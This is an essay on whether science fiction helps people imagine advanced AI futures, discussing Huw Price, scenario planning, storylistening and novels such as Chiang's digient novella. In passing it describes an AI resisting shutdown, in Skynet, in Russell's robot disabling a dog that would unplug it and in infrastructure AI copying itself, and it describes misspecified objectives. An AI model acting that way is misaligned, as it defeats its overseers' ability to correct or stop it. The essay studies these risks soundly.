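# Is science fiction useful for imagining the possible futures of advanced AI?

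## What it would mean for fiction to be useful here

People use science fiction, alongside expert surveys, forecasts and policy papers, to think about where artificial intelligence is going, but they disagree about whether they should. The philosopher Huw Price holds that fiction matters for understanding the scenarios that advanced AI could bring. Critics respond that authors choose futures for their drama, and that a well-told story makes a future seem more probable than it is. They disagree partly because "useful" covers several things, and a story can do one of them well and another badly.

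The AI future that film audiences know best is a machine army at war with humanity. In *The Terminator* (1984), the American defence network Skynet turns on the people who built it, and its robots hunt the survivors. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including this film. Suppose someone who can picture Skynet writes emergency plans for a national power grid and has to prepare for AI as part of her job. How, if at all, does the film help her prepare?

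The film has given her a causal chain that a planner can use, even without the robots. The pseudonymous writer skluug, in an essay defending the comparison between the film and real AI risk, points out that Skynet does not hate anybody. In the sequel's account, the military hands decisions about strategic defence over to Skynet, which learns very fast. Its operators panic and try to switch it off too late, and it fights back. She could ask whether the operators of her own grid can still switch the control software off, and what would stop working if they did.

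She has also picked up nonsense, such as a time-travelling assassin and a war in which humans more or less hold their own, which skluug notes the film needs for its plot. Nothing in the film separates the useful part from the rest. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that such films had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of armed robots that hate humanity will call the whole subject ridiculous. skluug replies that the core of the story is a real concern, and that denying the resemblance only confuses people. Both could be right, since Piper is mostly worried about what audiences end up believing, while skluug is mostly defending what the film helps them imagine.

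### Stories, scenarios and grades of future

Science fiction has no settled definition. The critic Darko Suvin required a world estranged from the author's own and worked out rationally, while Isaac Asimov defined the genre more loosely as literature about how people react to changes in science and technology. Either definition works for stories about AI, and both include much more than robot wars, such as a quiet novel about a widower and his chat program.

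Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including systems far more capable than any human. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines "artificial general intelligence" more narrowly, as the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. The broader term suits fiction better because novelists rarely limit AI to human level.

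A scenario describes one way the future could go, to help people think about it. Specialists define it more strictly. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) reviewed the literature on scenario planning and found broad agreement that a scenario concerns outside forces in some future, is possible and plausible, takes the form of a story, and belongs to a set of deliberately prepared alternatives. A 2014 glossary entry from the UN's climate panel, reproduced by the Openmod Initiative, also requires consistent assumptions and states that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. By these standards, *The Terminator* is a story about the future but not a scenario, because it doesn't belong to a set of alternatives and its makers had no duty to keep it plausible. A planner can still use it as a scenario if she checks its plausibility herself.

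"It could happen" hides three grades of claim, and Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, separates them.

- A *possible* future might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. Voros's example is warp drive. An AI example would be copying a living person's mind into a computer.
- A *plausible* future could happen given what we now understand of physics and society. A power company might give an AI system routine control of its grid and find, some years later, that it has no staff left who can run the grid by hand.
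- A *probable* future is likely, usually because current trends lead there. That nearly all American adults will soon have heard of AI chatbots is probable in this sense, since Pew Research Center found 72% who had in August 2024 and 87% in February 2026.

Whatever is probable is also plausible, and whatever is plausible is also possible, but the reverse does not hold. Much bad argument about AI comes from treating a possible future as a probable one without noticing. The grades are also judgements that people make at a particular time. Voros notes that the Moon landing went through most of them, from preposterous to accomplished fact. A planner who rejects every story that sounds absurd today will therefore reject some that she needs, though absurdity is not itself a reason to keep a story.

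### Predicting, widening the list, making a future concrete

Critics tend to judge science fiction by its predictions, even though many of its writers say prediction isn't their job. In *But Some are Useful*, the novelist Sullivan (2021) complains that people confuse the genre with futurism, which tries to say what will really happen. She argues that science fiction is valuable because it changes how readers think, and that it comes true only occasionally and in part. Lists of successful predictions prove little, because a literature this large will contain a correct guess about almost any invention, and the lists leave out the wrong guesses.

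A story can instead be useful by describing a possible future that the reader had not considered, even if that future is unlikely. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper on the constraints that any general intelligence must meet, uses fiction only in this way. It draws hypotheses from stories, then tests them against four independent bodies of evidence, so no step of its argument rests on a story. One example is Borges's "The Library of Babel", which the paper reads as an early sketch of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to mean anything. Under this method, the story can be useful even though Borges had no evidence about machine intelligence.

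Fiction can also make a possibility concrete enough to reason about. People can picture a future and still be unable to think it through. *Time and Possibility* (2023), an essay on conceivable futures, gives the extreme example of all existing knowledge turning out to be wrong. The idea is understandable, but nobody can work out what would happen next, because their reasoning would rely on the knowledge that had failed. "A superintelligence takes over" is often almost as hard to reason about until an author decides who gave the system which powers, what the operators noticed, and what they did. Andrew Cox, who studies AI in higher education, writes short fictions alongside his academic papers for this reason. He wants readers to look beyond technical feasibility and consider how a given system would affect the lives of the people working and studying around it.

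These jobs conflict, because a forecaster wants few details, since each one could turn out to be false, while a story needs many to make a future concrete. A detailed AI story will almost certainly not happen as written, but that is a problem only if readers come away thinking it will.

### How a story can help imagination and hurt expectation

*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) based its interviews with Hungarian students on the distinction between what a person can picture and what she thinks likely. Invented numbers for the grid planner illustrate the difference. Before she sees the film, she has three futures in mind for AI on her network over the next twenty years: nothing much changes (60%), the software makes expensive mistakes (30%), or attackers use AI to break in (10%). The film adds a fourth, in which the control system itself resists a shutdown, and this is a real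 gain in what she can imagine.

Suppose the evidence available to her would justify giving the new future 2%. The others should then shrink slightly, to 58.8%, 29.4% and 9.8%. If she instead gives it 25% because it is vivid, the others fall to 45%, 22.5% and 7.5%, and she may well move money away from ordinary network security, which needed it. She could also make the opposite error, which Piper feared, and dismiss the idea as something from films, give it 0%, and skim past an engineer's note that a test system had worked around a stop command. Her list of futures is the same in all three cases, but the probabilities differ, and the film gave her no information about what they should be.

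A story that supplies a missing possibility can also improve the planner's expectations, provided that she sets its weight by other means. Her original figures added up to 100% over three futures, so at least one of them was too high from the start. This partly supports John Verdon, who, commenting on Voros's essay, objects to talk of "probable" futures altogether because a probability makes sense only when the full range of outcomes is known beforehand, as with a die. His objection seems too strong, since a forecaster can always reserve some probability for "something else".

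### Coverage, detail, calibration and action

Four tests follow from this. The first is *coverage*, which is whether a story or body of stories adds possibilities. This depends on the reader, since another robot uprising adds nothing for someone who has already seen several. Coverage can't be stated as a percentage, because the whole range of futures includes some that nobody has thought of, but one can compare two sets and see which futures appear in only one of them.

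*Detail* concerns whether the author has worked out consequences. Asimov wrote in 1953 that it was easy to predict an automobile in 1880 and very hard to predict a traffic problem. The mailing-list post *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution* traces this remark and a later version by Robert Heinlein. The editor Frederik Pohl turned it into a standard for the genre, saying that a good story should predict the traffic jam. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) take Pohl's line as the model for laboratory work in which volunteers respond to simulations of technologies that do not exist yet. In their own studies of driverless cars, people asked as citizens wanted cars that would save as many lives as possible in an unavoidable crash, but as customers they wanted cars that put the passengers first. That conflict appears only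 when somebody works out what happens when people use the car, not in any specification of the car itself.

Plenty of AI fiction fails here. Sullivan observes that an author can introduce a godlike AI without explaining how it came about, because readers have met so many before, whereas a talking horse would need explaining. That missing explanation is most of what matters to someone preparing for advanced AI.

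*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, and fiction meets this standard if it leaves readers' probability judgements sound. Weather forecasts can be checked by seeing whether it rained on about a fifth of the days with a 20% forecast. Forecasts about advanced AI can't be checked this way because, as Sarma and colleagues report, the field lacks forecasts that have come due. A weaker but workable test is whether readers change their estimates only as far as the evidence in the story warrants, which for an invented plot will usually be not at all. There is some reason to doubt that readers pass this test. Sarma and colleagues also note that the framing of a question can shift experts' estimates of when AI will reach a given level by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of that level stays the same. This finding doesn't measure how far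 a film shifts anyone's estimates, but it suggests that beliefs about AI are easy to sway.

A story is useful for *action* if it changes what people prepare for. The usual example is asteroid preparedness. In an interview that skluug quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that astronomers saw a comet hit Jupiter, that the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* then drew wide attention, and that this coincided with lasting bipartisan support for asteroid preparedness. The films may have helped, but a real collision had already been on the news, and nobody knows how much the films added. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

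If Sarma and colleagues are right about planning, poor calibration is a less serious flaw than it might seem in a story that gets people to prepare. Defence planners do not wait for agreement on the odds of a war over Taiwan. They look for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and neglected, and work out responses. The report recommends treating AI in the same way, as a range of futures to prepare for. Rahwan and colleagues draw a reason to start early from the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people have the most power to steer a technology when they know least about its effects. If so, planners need a wide range of detailed scenarios, which fiction might supply. But they still have to judge which scenarios are plausible, and their budgets are limited. A planner who cannot tell a one-in-ten future from a one-in-ten-thousand future may prepare for the one she came across most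 recently instead of the more likely one.

### Which fiction?

It is easy to judge science fiction by only a few films. Ed Finn, who founded Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination in 2012, describes how his view of the genre changed in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He used to treat works such as *The Terminator* and *Gattaca* as shorthand that gave a group a shared starting point before the real discussion began. He later came to see science fiction as a partner of research, in which writers explore the "adjacent possible", the worlds within reach of present science and society.

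Both descriptions are fair, but they apply to different works. Famous films work as shorthand because everyone already knows them, which is also why they add little coverage. The exploring happens across thousands of novels and stories, from Iain M. Banks's Culture books to Martha Wells's *Murderbot Diaries*, that most people will never read. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) notes in passing that attention goes mainly to the most popular works. So the genre as a whole could pass the coverage test while the part that reaches the public fails. Having thousands of works does not guarantee variety either, since writers borrow from one another, and Sullivan thinks her colleagues repeatedly fall into the same patterns.

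Some stories are commissioned or written to explore a question. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, is mapping where different decisions about AI could lead and plans to give the maps to artists and writers to flesh out. Such fiction doesn't have to sell tickets and can start from trajectories that someone has thought through, but it is shaped by the commissioner's purpose. The institute's worldbuilding course aims to train people in hope rather than doom, and an author who selects futures for hopefulness has no better claim to calibration than one who selects them for spectacle. Cox's university stories have no studio or campaign behind them, but they have far fewer readers than *The Terminator* has viewers, which limits what they can do on the action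 test however good the detail is.

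## Huw Price's argument that we need imaginative fiction

Huw Price worked on the philosophy of time before he turned to artificial intelligence. He was the founding director of the Centre for Time in Sydney, moved to Cambridge in 2011, and held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy there until he retired in 2020. With the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, he set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could end humanity or its civilisation. He also directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from its launch in 2016 until 2021. According to the University of Cambridge, he became interested in AI risk when Tallinn said that in pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease.

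Tallinn's remark sounds like science fiction, and Price has had to answer that complaint from the start. He told the university that if the risks are significant, keeping them out of "serious" investigation because of how they sound is an additional danger. Years later, Price (2023) objected to a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and traced it to thought experiments.

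This defends ideas that happen to resemble fiction. The stronger claim, that people should go to fiction for ideas, does not follow. Price does not make that claim in either of his two long discussions of what we don't know about AI's future, a 2016 essay and an interview from about a year later. They contain parts of an argument for it, but the rest has to be reconstructed.

### The premises

1. We do not know the possible destinations of advanced AI. (Price's claim, close to his own words.)
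2. We cannot steer towards or away from a destination that nobody has conceived. (Mostly reconstruction. Price says that we should steer towards the destinations we want and away from the others.)
3. Analysis alone leaves some destinations unconceived. (Reconstruction.)
4. Fiction supplies some of the missing ones. (Reconstruction. Price mentions old stories, but for another purpose.)

If these premises are true, fiction improves our chances of steering well. But we *need* fiction only if nothing else could help us imagine the same destinations. We also can't infer from the premises how likely any destination is.

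### What we don't know about the destinations

In the interview, which the Templeton World Charity Foundation published, Price told the journalist Richard Sergay that someone designing a self-driving car knows it should get people safely and efficiently from A to B. We want AI to be safe too, he said, but "we don't know where B is". He makes the same point in the essay, *Now it’s time to prepare for the Machinocene*, with an image borrowed from Tallinn. If humanity were leaving for space in a fleet of giant ships, engineers would have to make the ships safe and see that everyone had food and a bed, but somebody would also have to work out where the fleet was going. Price thinks most of the attention in AI has gone to safety and short-term effects. He writes that we have some sense of regions to avoid, but "much of the map remains terra incognita".

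A great deal could depend on where advanced AI leads. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine", which would take over the work of inventing from humans. Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, and Good, half joking, put the machine at a "mega-Keynes", a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might instead do that much harm.

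Price goes further than Good and calls the payoff curve U-shaped, with utopia at one end, dystopia at the other and little in between. He seems to mean that very good and very bad outcomes are both more likely than middling ones. He expects a more normal curve for synthetic biology, with many benefits and a tail of disasters.

Saying that few possible futures lie between the extremes takes much more knowledge than saying that we don't know whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Someone has to have looked at the futures in the middle, and Price himself says that most of the map of possible futures is blank. A list of futures could easily leave out one in which AI makes electricity slightly cheaper and local government slightly worse.

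Price's remarks on extinction are better evidence that the map is poor. "Extinction" could mean that humans die out and nothing succeeds them. It could also mean that no purely biological humans remain, because everyone has adopted technology that makes them more than human. Or it could mean that human biology ends but machines with the qualities we value in people carry on as our metaphorical children. Price notes that a person might worry about all of these outcomes, only some, or none. People surveyed only about "the probability of extinction" would therefore be answering different questions.

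The first premise is roughly right, but it overstates our ignorance, since Price himself can list several destinations. A safer claim is that the list is incomplete and many of its entries are vague.

### Steering without a map

Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute states the second premise more bluntly than Price does. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," she told *Scientific American*. Taken literally, this is false. The grid planner who saw *The Terminator* can keep spare transformers, train staff to run the network by hand and refuse to let any one system control all of it. These measures would also help against failures she has never imagined.

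However, a machine may have a reason to defeat a general precaution such as an off switch. When Sergay asks about off switches, Price gives an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a smart machine has the job of keeping a kitchen floor clean. It goes around a hole in the floor because it could not clean from inside the hole. For the same reason, it disables the dog that is about to pull its cord out of the wall. Price says a much more capable machine in charge of infrastructure might find another power supply or keep copies of itself elsewhere.

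A planner who had never thought of this would install the switch and assume the problem was solved. She only has to imagine the dangers that would defeat her general precautions, but she can't tell which those are until she has thought of them. She also can't count on learning from the first failure. Price writes that humanity has to get this transition right the first time. People have learned where most technologies lead by developing and using them. If he is right, they will have to imagine some of what they would usually learn from experience.

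### Does analysis leave gaps?

Price offers little support for the third premise. He says that experts are notoriously bad at predicting, but someone can be aware of every possibility and still predict badly. His own list of extinctions even counts against the premise, because he could produce it without a story, just by asking who would be left and what they would be like.

In *Extreme Fabulations*, the critic Steven Shaviro makes the broader case that science fiction at its best offers a unique way to grapple with issues that neither argument nor evidence can settle. A casino can assign a probability to every outcome of a roulette wheel, but he says of much of the future, quoting Keynes, that "we simply do not know". He may be right about that, but if argument has failed to settle a question, somebody has already asked it, and the premise is about futures that nobody has thought of.

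Price's centre used other methods to look for such futures. In the Templeton interview, he describes a group that was adapting horizon scanning, a set of methods for spotting emerging issues early, for use on existential risks instead of environmental ones. His colleague Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then the centre's executive director, describes a workshop Tallinn helped organise, where a red team played out a harmful AI scenario and a blue team proposed ways to block it. Avin also thinks workshops, scenarios and role-plays may be the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, provided they are realistic and draw on data.

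A red team makes up events that have not happened, which is close to writing fiction. If "analysis" excludes making things up, it probably does leave gaps, but a red team might fill them as well as a novelist could. If red teaming counts as analysis, it is much less clear that there are gaps only fiction can fill. So the argument gives us a reason to want invention, but that invention need not come from novels or films.

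Science fiction stories may still be a good source. Ed Finn, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, lists questions a writer must answer about an imagined device, such as who pays for it, who maintains it, and what happens if you drop a piece of toast into it. Answering them leads an author to consider second- and third-order consequences that a group with one afternoon might never reach. Price also wants people from many backgrounds around the world to help decide where AI should go, since it will affect everyone. Many novelists who would never be invited to a workshop in Cambridge have already written down their views.

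### Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice

Price uses stories to explain how a machine could cause harm by doing as it was told. King Midas gave the wrong instruction when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he saw the problem only when his food turned to gold too. Price also names "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy gives a reasonable instruction by enchanting a broom to fetch water, but doesn't know how to stop it. When he splits the broom with an axe, both halves go on fetching water.

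Price also gives AI researchers' more technical version of this point. They treat an AI as a machine that maximises a complicated mathematical function of many variables. If the designers leave out a variable because it seems too obvious to mention, such as the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere, the machine may be able to do its job better by changing that variable.

The same thing could happen on a small scale on the planner's grid. Suppose she tells the software to minimise the yearly cost

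*C* = *F* + *R* + *D*,

where *F* is spending on fuel, *R* is spending on repairs, and *D* is spending on drills in which staff run the grid by hand. Nothing in *C* measures whether the staff still know how. If the drills have no effect on fuel or repairs, every pound cut from *D* lowers *C* by a pound, so *C* is lowest when *D* is zero. The software cancels the drills, exactly as its instructions require, and ten years later nobody can run the grid without it.

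Price's account suggests that the Midas myth did not help anyone discover this problem. He first says that we must be careful not to misspecify a machine's goals, and then adds that some of his colleagues like to point out famous fictional versions of the story. It sounds as though they already understood the problem and recognised it in the myth. By then, readers had known the myth for more than two thousand years, mostly as a lesson about greed, and it is hard to see how it could have warned them about machines before they had machines in mind.

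*Calling Attention to Elephants* (2024) is about "black elephants", a term Price credits to Peter Ho for large, visible dangers that nobody wants to deal with. Price writes that vivid metaphors can go unnoticed for years until one of the few people who are good at finding them comes along, and that they are easy to see afterwards, a description that fits Midas well. Most black elephants, he says, do not become obvious in this way once someone has spotted them, so explaining them is important. A minister who would never read a page about maximising functions can understand Midas in a minute. If it had never occurred to her that an obedient machine could be dangerous, she has learned of a new possibility from the myth, even though specialists already knew about it.

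Modern novels about AI often do the same at greater length. In Calum Chace's thriller *Pandora’s Brain*, a student gets caught between groups fighting over the first conscious machine. Two endorsers praise Chace for spreading ideas that other people already had. The novelist William Hertling lists mind uploading, human-level AI, and a very fast jump beyond that level. David Wood of the London Futurist Group says that the characters bring to light debates that had mainly taken place among academic philosophers and at futurist meetups.

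So the fourth premise is true if "missing" means missing from a particular reader's mind. None of Price's examples shows a story giving specialists a future they hadn't already imagined. Good's career doesn't show this either. By Price's account, Good and Turing were already convinced in the 1940s that machines would one day be smarter than people, two decades before Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Good's expertise informed the film, although earlier fiction may well have influenced him.

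The old tales also have endings that don't fit Price's argument. Dionysus lets Midas wash off his gift in a river, and the sorcerer comes home and stops the brooms. Each time, someone more powerful repairs the damage and the fool learns his lesson. Price's central concern is that if advanced AI went wrong, there would be no one more powerful to repair the damage.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection

In the same Templeton interview, Sergay asked Ó hÉigeartaigh whether his centre was trying to anticipate a future HAL, the ship's computer that kills its crew in *2001*. He said it was, to a certain extent, but he thought it could be dangerous to stay too close to Hollywood. A film needs a story arc and a protagonist, while real events often go quite differently and may be less exciting. If we focus on HAL or the Terminator, he said, "we are locking ourselves into only a small subset of possible scenarios",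 and perhaps not the most realistic ones.

Some evidence suggests that he is right about the narrowness. Scientific American reports that staff at the Future of Life Institute kept finding the Terminator in articles about their early work on AI risk. Avin writes that when people look further ahead, tropes and narratives older than the AI revolution guide their imagination.

A defender of fiction can reply that this is an argument against a narrow range of stories, and that the remedy is more varied ones. In 2018, an Arizona State University centre and the Open Technology Institute launched AI Policy Futures, a project that tried to provide them. *Center for Science and the Imagination and Open Technology Institute launch* (ASU News, 2018) quotes the project's co-director Kevin Bankston, who wanted AI experts, policy specialists and science fiction writers to imagine "an even broader range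 of possible futures for AI". Its advisers included Kanta Dihal from Price's Leverhulme Centre, whose AI Narratives project studies how people portray intelligent machines.

This is a good answer to the complaint about HAL and the Terminator, but it is weaker against Ó hÉigeartaigh's reason, because most novels also have an arc and a protagonist. The cancelled drills on the planner's grid would make a dull film and probably a dull novel, since nobody does anything wicked and nothing visible happens for ten years. A thousand more writers might skip the story for the same reason. A writer commissioned to tell it could perhaps make it interesting, which supports commissioning such stories, not reading whatever the market produces.

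Elsewhere in the interview, Ó hÉigeartaigh warns against assuming that an AI would think as we do. Aeroplanes don't fly the way birds do, he says, and a machine could likewise match our abilities while being more alien than any intelligence we have met. He doesn't apply this to fiction, but it is a difficulty for novelists, who usually want readers to follow what a character is thinking. His centre responded by studying decision theory, to replace some intuitions about how a machine would choose with a mathematical framework.

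His phrase about being locked in points to another problem, which is that the fourth premise counts only what fiction adds, not what it displaces. Suppose a film gives a planning group one new future, and the group talks about it so much that it never reaches two duller futures its members would have thought of without the film. The group ends up with a shorter list than if nobody had seen it. Price's premises don't establish how often that happens, which depends on how stories affect their audiences.

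Price does not rely on stories to estimate probabilities. When asked how large the existential risks are, he guessed that the figure for AI and for synthetic biology this century is between zero and 10%. He added that he was no expert and had got most of his estimate from talking to people who knew far more than he did.

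## How an invented story can teach something about real possibilities

In March 1944, the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a man trying to stop the use of a nuclear bomb on an alien planet. Nobody had built such a bomb, and the one Cartmill described wouldn't have worked. But he had picked out the hardest engineering problem then facing the Manhattan Project, separating the isotopes of uranium. The project's scientists discussed the story over lunch, and military intelligence investigated Cartmill and his editor, John W. Campbell, for a possible leak. Sarah Dillon and Claire Craig recount the episode in *Futures* (2023), a special issue of *Vector*, the British Science Fiction Association's journal.

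Fiction writers can make up whatever they like, so it is puzzling that anyone could learn about the world from their stories. "Deadline" is easy to explain because the useful part was real science, which Campbell had supplied. It is harder to explain how we could learn from a story about something nobody has seen, such as a society that shares its work with machines cleverer than people. Price's argument that fiction can supply destinations we have missed depends on stories of this kind.

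### A thought experiment with people in it

Philosophers also invent short cases, called thought experiments, to test general principles. In Philippa Foot's best-known one, a runaway train will kill five workers unless the driver diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The train doesn't have to be real for the case to show what we commit to by accepting a principle such as "save the greater number". De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that science fiction and fantasy serve a similar purpose at greater length.

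One example is Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), in which scientists simulate a population of conscious people for market research, and one of the scientists discovers that his own world is also a simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used probability theory to argue that either we very likely live in a simulation or future generations will never run such simulations. Both start from the idea that a world like ours could be simulated, but only Galouye goes on to ask what the builders owe the people inside.

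According to De Smedt and De Cruz, novelists and philosophers rely on the ordinary ability to imagine changing one link in a chain of events and follow what happens. In daily life people imagine small changes, such as having bought a house five years ago, and hardly ever wonder what would happen if planes fell upwards. Novelists and philosophers can change much more. Hal Clement set *Mission of Gravity* on a planet where gravity is three times Earth's at the equator and 700 times at the poles, kept the known laws of physics, and worked out what creatures could live there.

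A novel's length gives its author room for detail. People tend to imagine next week concretely but without much creativity, and the distant future creatively but in little detail. De Smedt and De Cruz think a good novel is both creative and concrete. In Joe Haldeman's *The Forever War*, soldiers travel so fast that a few months pass for them while centuries pass on Earth. After each tour they come home to find that food prices, medicine, sexual customs and even the language have changed.

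A novel or film also has characters whom the audience cares about. In an episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, enemies track a fleet of refugees, apparently through one passenger ship. The leaders destroy the ship, believing 1,345 people are on board, and save nearly 48,000. As in Foot's train example, a few die to save many, but here the president keeps a paper with the ship's name on her desk. De Smedt and De Cruz believe that caring about the characters helps people appraise a principle. It certainly helps them see what obeying the principle would be like, though the decision could feel terrible and still be right. In the original script, the pilots could see people inside the ship. The network objected, so the episode showed only ambiguous movement behind the portholes. A detail that might change a viewer's verdict therefore depended on what a broadcaster was willing to show.

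The same worry applies to an experiment that De Smedt and De Cruz cite. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave professional philosophers several versions of the train case and found that their order changed the philosophers' judgements. De Smedt and De Cruz conclude that context matters and that we should include more of it. But if the order of a few short cases can sway experts, a novelist who controls every detail can presumably sway them further. De Smedt and De Cruz also cite Djikic and colleagues, who found that people who had just read fiction minded uncertainty less than people who had read non-fiction of similar length and difficulty. That should help readers think of more futures, but it won't help them judge which ones could happen.

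Their main political example is Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), about a former penal colony on the Moon that wins independence from Earth. They read it as a test of libertarianism, the view that people and governments may restrict a person's liberty only to protect someone else's. Libertarians have to explain who would protect people's rights with hardly any government. Heinlein's colonists have customs instead of laws, and the friends of a murdered man kill the murderer. Libertarians also have to explain how today's property can be just when so much of it comes from slavery and looting. On the Moon this problem barely arises, because everyone's ancestors arrived as convicts with nothing.

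Someone who would argue with every page of a libertarian treatise may go along with Heinlein's novel long enough to learn what such a society would need. De Smedt and De Cruz go further and credit Heinlein with presenting in detail how an anarchist society could function. Their claim depends heavily on conditions that Heinlein chose, including the convict population, the empty Moon and avengers who nearly always punish the right person.

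### Putting in the traffic

Writing in Issues in Science and Technology, Ed Finn focuses more on the writer than on the reader. An author who answers practical questions about an invented device, such as who maintains it, gives the story what Finn calls "speculative specificity". Answering them can lead the author from imagining the car to imagining Pohl's traffic jam. Readers also learn the rules of the invented world and can use them to work out what would happen to a character the author never wrote about. Finn compares this to describing a couch: once someone has described it, everyone in the room can argue about where to put it.

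He has an example of a specialist learning something this way. After his centre published a story by Paolo Bacigalupi, the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that it had revealed "an important connection in robotics law that had never before occurred to me". Cybersalon, a London group that commissioned stories and had experts discuss them, reports similar reactions in Vector. Lucy Hooberman, a professor of digital media, said that stories about the health surveillance of old people had motivated her to do more research on how patients see their care. Price's own examples included no reactions like these. However, the organisers collected these remarks themselves, and nobody checked what the same experts would have thought of without a story.

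Finn also provides evidence that a story doesn't really force its author to work out a technology's consequences, since the author can cut to the next scene. He says *Star Trek*'s writers came up with the communicator but mostly missed spam, disinformation and social media. When he and his colleagues surveyed AI in contemporary fiction, they found it unclear who owned or controlled the systems, or even where a system began and ended.

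### Storylistening

Policymakers who want to use stories need a way to choose and interpret them. Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, and Craig, a former director of the UK Government Office for Science, propose one in *Storylistening* (2022). They use "storylistening" to mean gathering evidence from stories, alongside evidence from the sciences and elsewhere, to inform decisions. Both the book and a later paper, *From storytelling and narrative persuasion to storylistening and narrative evidence*, distinguish this from storytelling, which aims to persuade.

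In their scheme, stories can offer a new point of view on a problem, show how groups see themselves, help people anticipate futures, and act as models. A model leaves most things out so that people can reason about the rest. Jane Austen's novels, for example, model the rules of middle-class life in her England but leave out the wars and colonies. The film *Contagion* served as a model for Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, and helped him see the importance of an early vaccine strategy.

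Dillon and Craig's longest worked example, in Vector, is Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora* (2015). A ship run by an artificial mind carries settlers to another star over several generations. A virus kills many of those who land, and roughly half of the survivors turn back for Earth. To learn anything from the story, a reader needs what Dillon and Craig call a key, which states how features of the story correspond to features of the world. The ship has to recycle everything, as the Earth more or less does. Its passengers accept limits on travel and childbearing, which raises the question of what limits people on Earth would accept. The virus has no such counterpart. Robinson invented it, and biologists would have to work out whether distant planets have dangerous microbes.

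Dillon and Craig are careful to say that a story doesn't provide scientific knowledge, that not every story's details support a general point, and that listeners should survey many stories and look for the missing ones. They are less convincing when they liken novels to scientific models on the grounds that both represent the world indirectly. Officials can ask what data went into a climate model and compare its results with measured temperatures. What happens in *Aurora* mostly reflects what Robinson thought likely or what the plot needed. That is weak evidence at best, although a well-read novelist's judgement may still be worth having.

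### Raising a digient

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) gives a better idea of what a careful author can work out. It imagines a company called Blue Gamma that sells "digients", talking digital animals that live in an online world called Data Earth. A one-line scenario might read, "A company sells AI pets that have to learn from experience." The Cultural Gutter's *A Gift* (2010) spells out the story's assumption that useful intelligence comes only from experience and that nobody can compress experience. Someone therefore has to raise the digients.

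Blue Gamma's business model follows from this. The company can run newborn digients at high speed while they learn to see and move, which takes about a week. Once they start learning language, they need human company, and humans can't be sped up, so customers do most of the raising. Sales don't cover the development costs, so the company also charges for virtual food, and its income depends on owners staying entertained for years.

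Then the digients grow up and become demanding, and more and more owners suspend them. Suspending a digient stops the program but saves its memories, and while suspended it needs no food. Blue Gamma tries a breed designed to stay docile forever, but too few people buy it, and the company closes. It gives the remaining owners free food software and leaves them to manage alone.

Chiang applies the usual operations of software to something with a memory. When one digient repeats a trainer's swear word, a manager restores all of them to a version from three days before, and they lose their memory of first rolling down a hill. A digient called Tibo comes back from a month's suspension and insists that last month's outing was yesterday. His friends convince him otherwise, and he is sad about the lost month. One of them, Jax, then begs his trainer Ana never to suspend him. On a forum, an owner asks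 whether anyone might copy their digients, and another replies that nobody would bother, because you can't even give them away. Soon afterwards an intruder copies one, disables its protection against pain and broadcasts its torture. Later, as Kara.Reviews' *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* describes, Data Earth becomes obsolete and the digients' friends move to a newer world that the digients' software can't run on. One owner raises money for converting the software by selling rights in his digient to a sex-toy company.

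A competent analyst could have predicted some of this from the one-line version. Start-ups fail, and a security engineer would have immediately listed illicit copying. The analyst would be more likely to miss how these problems interact. A digient takes many years to mature but the market for it lasts only a few, so it outlives both the company that made it and the virtual world it lives in. Digients' low price makes them hardly worth stealing for money, but it doesn't deter a sadist. And suspending Tibo harms him because his friends carry on without him. Ana realises that if the company suspended the whole group together, none of them would fall behind the others.

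The grid planner from earlier could use the novella without believing in digients. Suppose her control software has spent five years adapting to her network. She might ask who would maintain it if the supplier closed, and how much it would have to relearn if engineers restored last year's version after a fault. Her plan probably assumed that the supplier would still be there, though nobody had written that down, and Chiang's plot could lead her to notice this. *Looking Beyond the Ghost Scenario*, an Oxford scholar's reply to Finn in Issues in Science and Technology, calls such a bundle of unspoken assumptions a "ghost scenario".

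### From conceivable to possible

A critic can accept all of this and point out that Chiang chose what happened. He made the digients difficult, but he could just as easily have made them sweeter every year and Blue Gamma rich. A story shows that somebody can imagine a series of events, and people can imagine things that can't happen.

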